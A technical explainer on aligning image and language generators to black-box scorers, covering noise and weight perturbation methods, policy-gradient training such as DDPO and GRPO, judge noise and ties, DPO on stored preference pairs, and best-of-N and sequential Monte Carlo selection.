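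They tested all three on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards, JPEG file size and the LAION aesthetic score, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. They optimised all the noise that the sampler uses, which is more than 800,000 numbers over 50 steps. ZO-SGD used 16 perturbations per step, and in that many dimensions the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient would be about 0.004. It was the slowest on both rewards, and its scores varied so much that the researchers plotted the best score so far instead of the current one. Hybrid-1 did badly on the aesthetic score. The researchers attribute this to its queries, which add random noise to the pixels and so produce images unlike those the scorer was built to judge. Hybrid-2 avoids this problem by sending the scorer only images that the generator made, and it was the fastest and finished highest on both rewards.

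Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the noise. For a small step, each perturbation contributes, up to a constant, $(\nabla f\cdot v)\,J^\top J v$ in Hybrid-2 and $(\nabla f\cdot v)\,v$ in ZO-SGD. Each score therefore gives Hybrid-2 no more information than it gives ZO-SGD. But the factor $J^\top J$, which comes from the generator, enlarges the update along directions in which noise visibly changes the picture and shrinks it along those in which noise hardly matters. If most of the 800,000 directions hardly matter, this removes a lot of useless movement.

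Tang and colleagues gave the methods equal computing time, which allowed 16 perturbations per step for ZO-SGD, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2. Hybrid-2's advantage would therefore be even larger for an API customer who pays per query. The hybrids can't be used when the generator is also closed, or when its owner lacks the resources to backpropagate through it.

### Many small groups of pictures

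*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* introduces ZeNO, which needs no derivatives of either network. Its developers tested it on generators that make a picture in one step. One round works as follows:

1. The program makes 16 variations of the current noise, $\sqrt{0.99}\,z + 0.1\,\epsilon_n$, where each $\epsilon_n$ is fresh Gaussian noise.
2. The generator turns them into pictures and the scorer rates each one.
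3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and uses the results as weights in an average of the $\epsilon_n$.
4. It shrinks $z$ slightly, adds 1.5 times that average and a little new random noise, then rescales the result to $\sqrt d$, the typical length of Gaussian noise.

The method comes from path-integral control, a branch of control theory. There, the ideal push weights each variation by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ is a constant. With few samples, one picture can get nearly all the weight. If three pictures score 6.0, 6.1 and 6.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the third gets 98%. ZeNO replaces the exponential with a linear function of the score, which gave clearly higher rewards in its developers' tests. The result is essentially the one-sided estimator with the group average as the baseline.

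The main experiments ran 200 rounds, or 3,200 scored pictures for each final picture. At one query per second, that is 53 minutes. On two parts of GenEval, the prompt-matching test, the developers compared ZeNO with picking the best of many independent pictures, using the same number of generator calls:

| Generator and task | No optimisation | Best of many | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, counting objects | 0.163 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
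| DMD2, placing objects | 0.090 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo, counting objects | 0.513 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| SDXL-Turbo, placing objects | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.680 |

ZeNO won on counting but lost on position. Its developers attribute the losses to its dependence on the starting noise, because it explores only nearby pictures. If all 16 variations put the dog on the wrong side of the cat and get the same score, every weight in step 3 is zero and the round is a random walk. Independent samples avoid this problem because each starts with a new layout.

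ZeNO also did better than two methods that use the true gradient. On LCM, a one-step generator, ZeNO reached an aesthetic score of 6.15 with the same number of generator calls as the other two. Ψ-Sampler reached 5.90, and ORIGEN reached 4.45, slightly below the 4.59 of unoptimised pictures. ZeNO's developers suggest that gradients through such a generator can reflect local quirks that don't lead to better pictures. If so, the blur from larger steps helps by smoothing them out. This is only one set of generators and settings, though, and the result doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, where methods that use the gradient still do better.

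### Spreading the cost over training

ZeNO has to start again for every picture. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the generator, so that it needs no queries after training. The paper's method, FAV, computes a small move for each generated picture in a batch. Part of the move pulls the picture towards pictures from the original generator, part follows the reward's gradient, and part pushes the picture away from its neighbours to preserve variety. The generator then learns to produce the moved pictures directly. All of this happens in the feature space of an image encoder.

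A variant called FAV-B estimates the reward's gradient from scores. Each picture's move is an average over the batch, with more weight on similar pictures, so with 16 generated pictures per prompt or class, errors in individual estimates can partly cancel. On a four-step generator, FAV-B did better than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty at making JPEG files both smaller and larger, and it trained about 1.5 times as fast.

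The comparison probably makes FAV-B look somewhat better than it is. Flow-GRPO is designed for a generator that takes many small steps, so Lee and colleagues had to treat a few-step model's average velocity as if it were the velocity at each instant. They also measured speed by training time, which doesn't account for the cost of queries because JPEG sizes are free to compute. A batch has 128 newly generated pictures, and even one pair of scores for each would take 256 queries per training step. Over 200 steps, the length of the runs on the aesthetic score, that would be 51,200 queries, as many as ZeNO uses for 16 pictures. Training would therefore save many queries for a customer who wants thousands of pictures, but would use far more than necessary for a single picture.

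### Changing the empty prompt

Many text-to-image models make two predictions at each denoising step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between them. The remaining image method, Null-TTA, adjusts the list of numbers that represents the empty prompt, and leaves the source noise and the weights unchanged. It also penalises moving that list or the model's predictions too far from the originals. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) describe the method in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*.

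For a reward without a gradient, they use the one-sided estimator with four directions and a step of 0.02. They tested it on JPEG file size with Stable Diffusion 1.5, against Tang and colleagues' method:

| | File size | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 kB | 0.218 | 5.24 | 0.34 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 30.1 kB | 0.190 | 3.99 | −1.54 |
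| Null-TTA | 33.7 kB | 0.204 | 4.65 | −0.89 |

Null-TTA compressed the pictures slightly less than its rival but also damaged them less, even though the rival used the generator's gradient. Kim and colleagues argue that changes to a text representation tend to be meaningful, whereas changes to source noise can produce patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. Null-TTA probably did well because a few directions in the text representation account for most of the change in score. Having fewer numbers to adjust can't explain the result, because the text representation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than the starting noise. With that many numbers, an estimate from four random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.008 with the true gradient.

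The number of queries is still high. Null-TTA makes between 5 and 25 updates at each denoising step, so with 100 steps and five scores per update, one picture takes between 2,500 and 12,500 queries. Most of these queries score a prediction of the finished picture, which is poor early on, when the array is still mostly noise. A scorer trained on clean pictures may score these early predictions unreliably. The method also can't work on generators that don't use an empty prompt.

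### Perturbing a language model's weights

Text has no source noise that a developer can nudge to get a slightly different answer. A developer can nudge the model's weights instead, which is what evolution strategies do. The program makes $K$ copies of the model and adds different Gaussian noise $\sigma\epsilon_k$ to the weights of each. Every copy answers the same prompts, and the scorer grades the answers. If $R_k$ is the average score of copy $k$ and $\bar R$ the average over all copies, the update is

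$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{K\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k - \bar R)\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The weights move towards copies that scored above average and away from the rest. This works even though text is discrete, because the average score over all possible random copies changes smoothly with the weights, even where a single copy's text changes abruptly. The method doesn't require differentiating the scorer or the language model.

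*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of the technique to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, without first reducing the number of dimensions. It presents the technique as an alternative to reinforcement learning. For a model with a billion weights, 30 copies would give a cosine of only about 0.0002 with the true gradient, so the result is good evidence against judging feasibility by the raw parameter count. It also fits the calculation above, in which the number of scores needed depends on the number of directions in which the score curves.

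A method that works without backpropagation can still need many queries. With 30 copies and 200 prompts, one update takes 6,000 scores, and 100 updates take 600,000, or about a week at one per second. Averaging over 200 answers reduces a judge's random errors by a factor of 14, which helps because the copies' true averages may be close together. But reducing each copy's scores to one number discards the information about which answers scored well, which policy-gradient methods keep.

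Evolution strategies fail when the perturbed copies of the model all get the same score. If the perturbation is too small and each copy always picks its most probable token, all copies may write the same text, and the update is zero. If the perturbation is too large, they may all write nonsense. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a task that is too hard for every copy also gives no signal.

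### Comparisons instead of scores

Some judges can say only which of two outputs is better. A customer can still estimate a direction by keeping the sign of the difference and discarding its size:

$$\hat g = \operatorname{sign}\big(f(z+\mu v) - f(z)\big)\, v$$

For a small step and Gaussian directions, the estimate from comparisons averages to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\nabla f/\|\nabla f\|$, which points along the gradient. With 16 comparisons in 16,384 dimensions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.025, against 0.031 with exact scores. About 57% more comparisons make up the difference. Most of the error comes from testing so few directions, so measuring the slope along each one more precisely helps little.

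The idea also works on weights, with a judge comparing a perturbed model's answers with the current model's. Duchi and colleagues cite earlier comparison-based algorithms for some convex problems. ComPO, a method published in 2025, aligns a language model by comparing it with perturbed copies of itself.

A comparison can't measure the length of the gradient. Near the best point, the true gradient shrinks and a score-based estimate shrinks with it, but a sign-based estimate stays the same length. The customer therefore has to reduce the step size on a schedule, or the search will keep overshooting. When two outputs are nearly equal, a judge that answers at random gives no information about small changes, and one that favours whichever output comes first gives the same answer for every direction. The estimate built from that constant answer averages to zero over Gaussian directions, so the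 search becomes a random walk. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of queries.

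## How is a model trained when the scorer returns only scores?

The methods in the previous section make random changes to a generator's inputs or weights and measure how the score responds. Most generators already draw their outputs at random, and the developer can often compute the probability of each output drawn. Policy-gradient methods use those probabilities, and only one number per output from the scorer, to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

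### Why a number is enough

Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$. Its average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. The scorer doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, we can replace $\nabla\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla\log\pi_\theta$:

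$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The developer samples some outputs from the model, gets a score for each, multiplies each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averages the results. This calculation does not use $\nabla_y r$, which the API does not return.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. In the earlier example, the generator's outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the generator has one adjustable number (a logit) per output, and raising C's number makes C more likely, the true slope of the average reward with respect to C's number is 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. A single draw gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the output is C, −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 if it is B, and −0.1 × 0 = 0 if it is A.

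| Rewards for A, B and C | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.15 | 3.55 |
| −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average training update, because the probabilities always sum to one, so their changes cancel. But if a scorer returns 10, 11 and 12, training on the raw scores would take about 78 times as many queries to reach the same precision as first subtracting the average score, which is called a baseline. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so training always needs some baseline, and much of the history of these methods is about finding a good one.

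### Applying it to denoising

For a language model, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture can't practically be computed, because countless noise paths can lead to the same picture. In 2023 two groups got around this by treating each denoising step as a separate random decision. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* introduced one such method, DDPO, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented another in *DPOK*.

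With a sampler that adds fresh noise, each step gives $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\epsilon_t$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise. The probability of that step is a simple Gaussian formula, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \Big(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t}$$

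Training moves the network's predictions towards the random pushes a picture received during generation if the picture scores above the baseline, and away from them if it scores below. Each term involves a single evaluation of the network, so the program can process the steps one at a time instead of holding the whole chain in memory, as backpropagation from the reward requires.

The drawback is that a single score applies to all the steps and doesn't show which of the sampler's many random numbers helped. Lamba and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment, since a fault in the picture may come from an early step or a late one. Only averaging over many pictures separates the useful random changes from the irrelevant ones.

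One round of DDPO works as follows:

1. The generator makes 256 pictures in 50 steps each, and the scorer rates them.
2. The program subtracts a running average of the scores for the same prompt and divides by their running standard deviation.
3. It makes four updates from these pictures. After the first update the pictures come from a slightly outdated generator, so the program weights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.
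4. It removes the incentive to push that ratio further than 0.0001 from 1, a much tighter limit than reinforcement learning normally uses.

At this rate, the 50,000 queries in the aesthetic-score experiment above amount to about 195 rounds. A smaller test in the same paper used only the prompt "wolf", and the average aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 queries. Universal guidance, a gradient-based method, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the trained model.

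DDPO also trained a generator to match its pictures to 135 prompts, each combining one of 45 animals with one of three activities. LLaVA described each picture, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, compared the description with the prompt. Before training, the generator never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, because there were no successes to reinforce. They improved because what the generator learned from other prompts carried over.

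A simpler score-only approach is to generate many pictures, keep or favour the best ones, and train on them with ordinary supervised training. DDPO beat two versions of this approach on file size and aesthetic score with the same number of queries. Fan and colleagues add that such training only imitates good examples from a fixed set made by the original generator. Training on fresh pictures lets the generator reach high-scoring pictures that the original would rarely have made.

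Fan and colleagues' own method, DPOK, also includes the KL penalty. The divergence between two generators' finished pictures is as hard to compute as the probability of a picture, so they penalise an upper bound on it: the sum of the divergences at each step. For two Gaussians with the same variance, each term is $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. The penalty requires extra computation but no extra queries to the scorer.

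DDPO's developers compared it with DPOK on DPOK's four prompts, using ImageReward as the scorer and 20,000 queries. DDPO scored higher on all four without a KL penalty. But they took DPOK's scores from its paper and trained DDPO with different settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the penalty itself helps or hurts.

### Why more prompts made training unstable

These early successes involved few prompts. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that DPOK had shown promising results on about 200 prompts and DDPO had trained stably on about 400, but that DDPO became unstable with more. The baseline may be part of the reason. With 400 prompts and 256 pictures per round, each prompt comes up about every second round, so its running average stays current. With 100,000 prompts, each comes up about once in 390 rounds, by which time the generator has changed and the old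 average, if there is one, is of little use.

Deng and colleagues dropped the policy gradient and turned the problem into regression. Their starting point is the exact solution of the alignment objective, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for every picture made from one prompt. Subtracting the equation for one picture from that for another therefore removes the quantity nobody can compute:

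$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, with the current generator in place of $\pi^*$ and complete denoising paths in place of finished pictures. Suppose two pictures score 6.4 and 6.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The right-hand side is $(6.4-6.1)/0.1 = 3$, so training should raise the odds of the first picture relative to the second by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. If the odds have risen only by a factor of $e$, the left-hand side is 1 and the loss is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. Deng and colleagues prove that a generator with zero loss on all pairs is exactly the optimum.

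The regression was also unstable at first, and the pictures soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this by limiting how far each update could move the generator, much as DDPO does. With that limit, the method matched established reinforcement learning on small prompt sets and trained stably on more than 100,000 prompts, where the policy-gradient methods failed completely. The rewards came from open scorers, including a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. A developer could replace them with an API without changing the method, because the loss uses the scorer only for the difference between two scores.

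### Groups of outputs for one prompt

The failure of policy gradients on large prompt sets turned out to be temporary. GRPO solves the baseline problem because all the outputs that it compares come from the same prompt and the same round. No running average can go stale, and the developer doesn't have to train a second network to predict the average score. Each output's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

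where $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. The advantage replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought this to modern image generators in 2025. Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise, so their steps have no probabilities to differentiate. Flow-GRPO adds noise to each step and corrects the velocity to compensate. If $v$ is the model's velocity and $p_s$ is the distribution of partly finished pictures at time $s$, the sampler follows

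$$dx = \Big(v + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p_s(x)\Big)ds + \sigma\,dW$$

The random term $\sigma\,dW$ spreads the pictures out, and the correction pulls them back towards more probable ones just enough to leave their distribution unchanged. The correction needs no extra network, because the program can calculate it from the velocity. Flow-GRPO also uses fewer denoising steps during training than afterwards, which reduces the computation needed for each picture but not the number of queries.

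DanceGRPO applies the same idea to both diffusion and flow models, and to video as well as images. It starts all the samples in a group from the same noise, so differences in score come only from the noise added at later steps. Training can reinforce those later random choices. DanceGRPO also trains on only some of the steps to save computation. Both methods need enough small random steps, and policy gradients can fail on generators that make an image in only two steps.

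The GenEval results quoted earlier for Flow-GRPO and its successor TempFlow-GRPO would be expensive to reproduce with a scorer behind an API. Flow-GRPO's 5,600 steps would require 1.4 million scores at DDPO's 256 pictures per step, and collecting them would take nearly 17 days at one query per second. GenEval runs on the developer's own machines, so those scores involved no API fees.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent example among language models, a system that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work. The developers started from the open model Qwen3.5-397B and used many judge-based rewards in the reinforcement-learning stage, with a variant of GRPO. The average score on their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, although several other training stages contributed to that gain.

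### One group, step by step

Suppose a judge scores eight answers to one question, giving six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263.

| Score | Number of answers | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

The update lowers the probability of the worst answer the most and raises the probability of the six good answers equally, because they all received the same score. Those six account for the 15 ties among the 28 possible pairs of answers. If one of the six is excellent and another barely adequate, training won't favour the excellent one.

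An answer's advantage also depends heavily on the other scores in its group. Without the zero, the other seven scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.07, and the answer that scored 0.6 would have an advantage of −2.45 instead of −0.28, even though its quality and score would be the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rounding more harmful. Imagine eight answers that a judge privately rates between 7.1 and 7.4 and reports as 7. All the advantages are zero, and the customer has paid for eight queries and learned nothing. If one of them creeps up to 7.5 and the judge reports 8, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. One mark out of ten produces exactly the same advantages as a jump from 0 to 10 would. (Developers divide by the standard deviation because it stops rewards with a large spread from dominating those with a small one.)

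A judge that returns only pass or fail wastes more queries as the generator improves, because a group of answers that all get the same verdict gives no training signal. If each of eight answers passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% when half the answers pass, 43% when 90% pass, and 92% when 99% pass, as with a safety classifier that flags one answer in a hundred.

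Random errors in the judge's scores can cause updates even when the answers are equally good. If a group of eight equally good answers gets scores that vary by a few hundredths, standardising enlarges those errors until they look like real differences in quality, and the resulting update is as large as any other. These updates mostly cancel over many groups, but the customer still pays for them.

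### How often judges tie, and whether it matters

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions with eight answers per question. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The judges were the open models Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and a stronger model graded the results.

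In their standard set-up, the judge looked at one criterion per call, wrote an explanation and then answered true or false. Between 26% and 38% of pairs tied, and in 3% to 8% of groups all eight answers got the same reward. Some changes to the procedure raised these figures sharply. The table gives four comparisons, with test scores on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions:

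| Generator, judge and subject | Procedure | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, small judge, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 |
| | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, small judge, science | One criterion per call | 32.5% | 4.7% | 0.302 |
| | All criteria in one call | 57.0% | 25.3% | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, larger judge, science | One criterion per call | 28.9% | 4.3% | 0.522 |
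| | All criteria in one call | 35.9% | 7.6% | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, larger judge, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 |
| | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 |

Ties are a poor predictor of how well the trained model does. In the last comparison, uniform groups became six times as common, and the test score didn't fall. In the second comparison, the score on held-out questions held steady, but the score on a separate science test dropped from 0.371 to 0.332. A uniform group has no effect on the update, so the remaining groups may be enough. In the worst case, though, 39% of the groups an API customer paid to score would have provided no training signal.

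Finer-grained scores helped a little. When the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, ties became less common in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject, and the trained models scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the larger judge, they scored higher in seven of eight, mostly by small amounts. But the larger judge's ratings agreed less with a consensus of three stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more accurate judging procedure doesn't always train the better model. Ratings were also more repeatable than verdicts in seven of the eight combinations, which may explain part of their advantage.

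Checking all criteria in one call gave the better result in only six of 16 comparisons. But if each question has ten criteria, it reduces the number of calls needed to score a group from 80 to 8. The losses were small with the larger judge, so this tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a customer who pays per call for a capable commercial judge.

*QUBRIC* (2026) also trains language models on lists of criteria, but unlike these experiments, it used a commercial judge as the reward. It compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with two open judges, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. The 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with the other two. The 235-billion-parameter judge produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed. Claude Sonnet gave higher marks to longer answers, and more answers from the model trained with it reached the length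 limit. A customer may therefore gain little from using the most capable judge on the market.

### Checking a judge before training on it

Some of the spread in a group's scores reflects real differences between answers, and some is the judge's own inconsistency. Chen and colleagues separate the two before they train on a judge:

1. They take a fixed set of prompts with several answers each, and send every answer to the same judge several times.
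2. The variance among repeated scores for the same answer, averaged over all answers, is the judge noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$.
3. They pick one of the repeated scores at random for each answer, since training scores each answer only once, and compute the average variance within a group, $\sigma^2_{\text{group}}$.
4. They subtract the noise to get the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

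Suppose repeated scores for one answer have a variance of 0.01 and single scores for different answers have a variance of 0.02. The ratio is 1, and half of the variance that training would act on is noise. If the variance across answers were only 0.011, the ratio would be about 0.3. A judge that marked at random would have a ratio of zero on average, however widely its scores varied.

With standardised advantages and large groups, noise multiplies the number of groups needed for the same precision by about $1 + 1/\text{SNR}^2$, which is 1.25 when the SNR is 2, 2 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 0.5. A check with 50 prompts, eight answers per prompt and five calls per answer takes 2,000 queries, a small fraction of the number used in a training run.

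Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, though imperfectly. They use it to reject bad set-ups but don't try to maximise it. A judge that always prefers longer answers could be consistent and score well on this test, so they also compare judges' marks with those of human experts. They avoid asking for one overall mark, because a judge may weigh aspects of quality differently each time. Instead, for several kinds of task, their judges give marks from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, which the program combines by geometric mean. The geometric mean of 7, 7, 7 and 1 is 4.3, while the ordinary average is 5.5, so a serious weakness lowers the total more. Combining several marks also allows many more possible totals than a single mark, which should make ties rarer.

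### Turning scores into preference pairs

A developer can also finish all the scoring before training begins. The generator produces several answers to each prompt, the API scores them once, and the developer stores pairs of a higher-scoring answer $y_w$ and a lower-scoring answer $y_l$. The developer then trains the generator on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced.

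DPO uses the same cancellation of $Z$ as Deng and colleagues' method, which it inspired. The scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

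At the start, the generator equals the reference, so $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 when $m$ reaches 1. The formula uses only the order of the two answers, not their scores.

Chen and colleagues give an example of such a pair, two summaries of an English court document with factuality scores of 0.94 and 0.71. The higher-scoring summary became the chosen answer, and the other, which cited a case that the document didn't, became the rejected one.

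Reusing stored labels can save a lot of queries. Scoring two answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 20,000 queries, and the developer can then train as often as needed with different values of $\beta$, different random seeds or a different generator. Ten reinforcement-learning runs of 50,000 queries each would take 500,000. Training can also continue if the API is slow, unavailable or changed. Larger groups yield more pairs per query. The eight answers in the worked example give 13 usable pairs after the 15 ties are removed. These pairs aren't independent, because they all come from the same eight scores.

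Image generators need an adapted loss because $\pi_\theta(y)$ can't be computed for a finished picture. Lamba and colleagues point out that preference training carries over between kinds of generator, but each kind needs its own way of estimating probabilities. These estimates are noisy even for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, and LLaDA 1.5 introduces ways to reduce that noise.

Like the rankings discussed earlier, stored pairs lose the spacing between scores. A small gap may also be only noise. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, two answers whose true scores differ by 0.05 are ranked in the wrong order 36% of the time, while a true difference of 0.3 is reversed less than 2% of the time. Dropping pairs with close scores removes most of the wrong labels.

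Training on labels without margins also weakens the restraint on the generator. If a pair always has the same label, the DPO loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so no finite $m$ minimizes it. The reward gap would give $m$ a finite target. A developer who has stored the scores can restore that target by training on $r_w - r_l$ directly, as Deng and colleagues do, or by replacing the fixed label with a probability. For instance, if the gap is 1, the developer can set the label to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer wins, and the loss is then lowest at $m = 1$. The developer first needs to rescale the API's scores, because a gap of 1 on the provider's scale may not correspond to a 73% probability.

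The other loss is harder to repair. The stored answers came from the generator before training. As training changes the generator, it begins to write answers unlike any in the collection, and the old labels don't show whether those are good. Deng and colleagues tested this for their pairwise method and found that sampling new pictures from a recent copy of the generator gave clearly better results than using a fixed set from the original. Refreshing the pairs every few hundred updates could be a compromise, but each refresh requires another round of queries.

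Chen and colleagues train with DPO on stored pairs first, then with reinforcement learning on live scores. To check that DPO hadn't narrowed the range of answers too much for reinforcement learning to build on, they measured the expected best reward among $k$ answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this measure is 0.5 for $k = 1$ and 0.67 for $k = 2$. A model that had only learned to repeat one decent answer would do better at $k = 1$ but gain nothing from more attempts. On prompts held out of the DPO stage, the trained model did better than its predecessor at every $k$ they tried, and it kept improving as $k$ grew. The same order makes sense for an API customer on cost alone, because the live queries then go to a generator that has already learned what it can from the cheap, stored labels.

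## How can outputs be improved without training the model?

Training needs tens of thousands of scores before it improves any output, and the resulting generator is tuned to one scorer. A developer who wants only a few good outputs can keep the generator's weights fixed and use the scorer queries to improve those outputs directly.

### Best-of-N

The simplest method is best-of-N. The generator makes $N$ outputs for one prompt, the API scores each of them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes $N$ queries and works for both text and images. It needs only the generator's outputs, so the generator can be closed too. The queries are independent, so the developer can send them all at once. If the API only compares pairs, a knockout tournament finds the winner in $N-1$ comparisons.

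Choosing the best output changes the distribution of outputs, and a short calculation gives the size of the change. Let $F$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a particular output. That output is the winner if it is one of the $N$ and the other $N-1$ all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its original probability by $N F^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winners. For winners, $\ln F$ averages $-1/N$, which gives

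$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound if some do. At $N = 16$ it gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The next table adds the expected gain in score for a prompt whose scores follow a normal distribution:

| N | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence |
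|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 5.93 |

The first 16 queries gain 1.77 standard deviations, and the next 240 gain only 1.06. After $N$ outputs, the chance that one more will beat them all is $1/(N+1)$, so after 400 scored pictures, the next query has a 1 in 401 chance of improving on the best. Repeated sampling is also unlikely to produce outputs that the generator almost never makes. If one picture in 10,000 shows what the prompt asked for, 800 attempts have only an 8% chance of producing one.

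A noisy judge reduces the gain further, because the winner's high score is partly luck. Suppose the judge's random errors vary as much as the true quality does. With 16 outputs, the winning score will be about 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but the winner's true quality will be only about 1.25 above it. Scoring the top few outputs again before choosing takes only a few more calls to the judge and recovers some of the loss.

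### Scoring half-finished pictures

Best-of-N completes every picture, including those that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo steering tries to abandon the bad ones sooner:

1. The sampler starts several pictures, called particles, and runs them side by side for some denoising steps.
2. A predictor estimates the finished picture for each particle, and the API scores the estimates.
3. The program draws a new set of particles from the old one with replacement, giving a particle with score $s$ a weight of $e^{s/\beta}$.
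4. The particles continue with fresh random noise, so that copies of the same particle drift apart. The cycle repeats until the pictures are finished.

Suppose four particles have predicted scores of 5.5, 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Their weights are 2%, 9%, 24% and 65%, so the new set of four will contain 2.6 copies of the best particle on average and will rarely include the worst. In later rounds, the weight depends on the change in score since the previous round, because using the full score would count an early lead again in every round.

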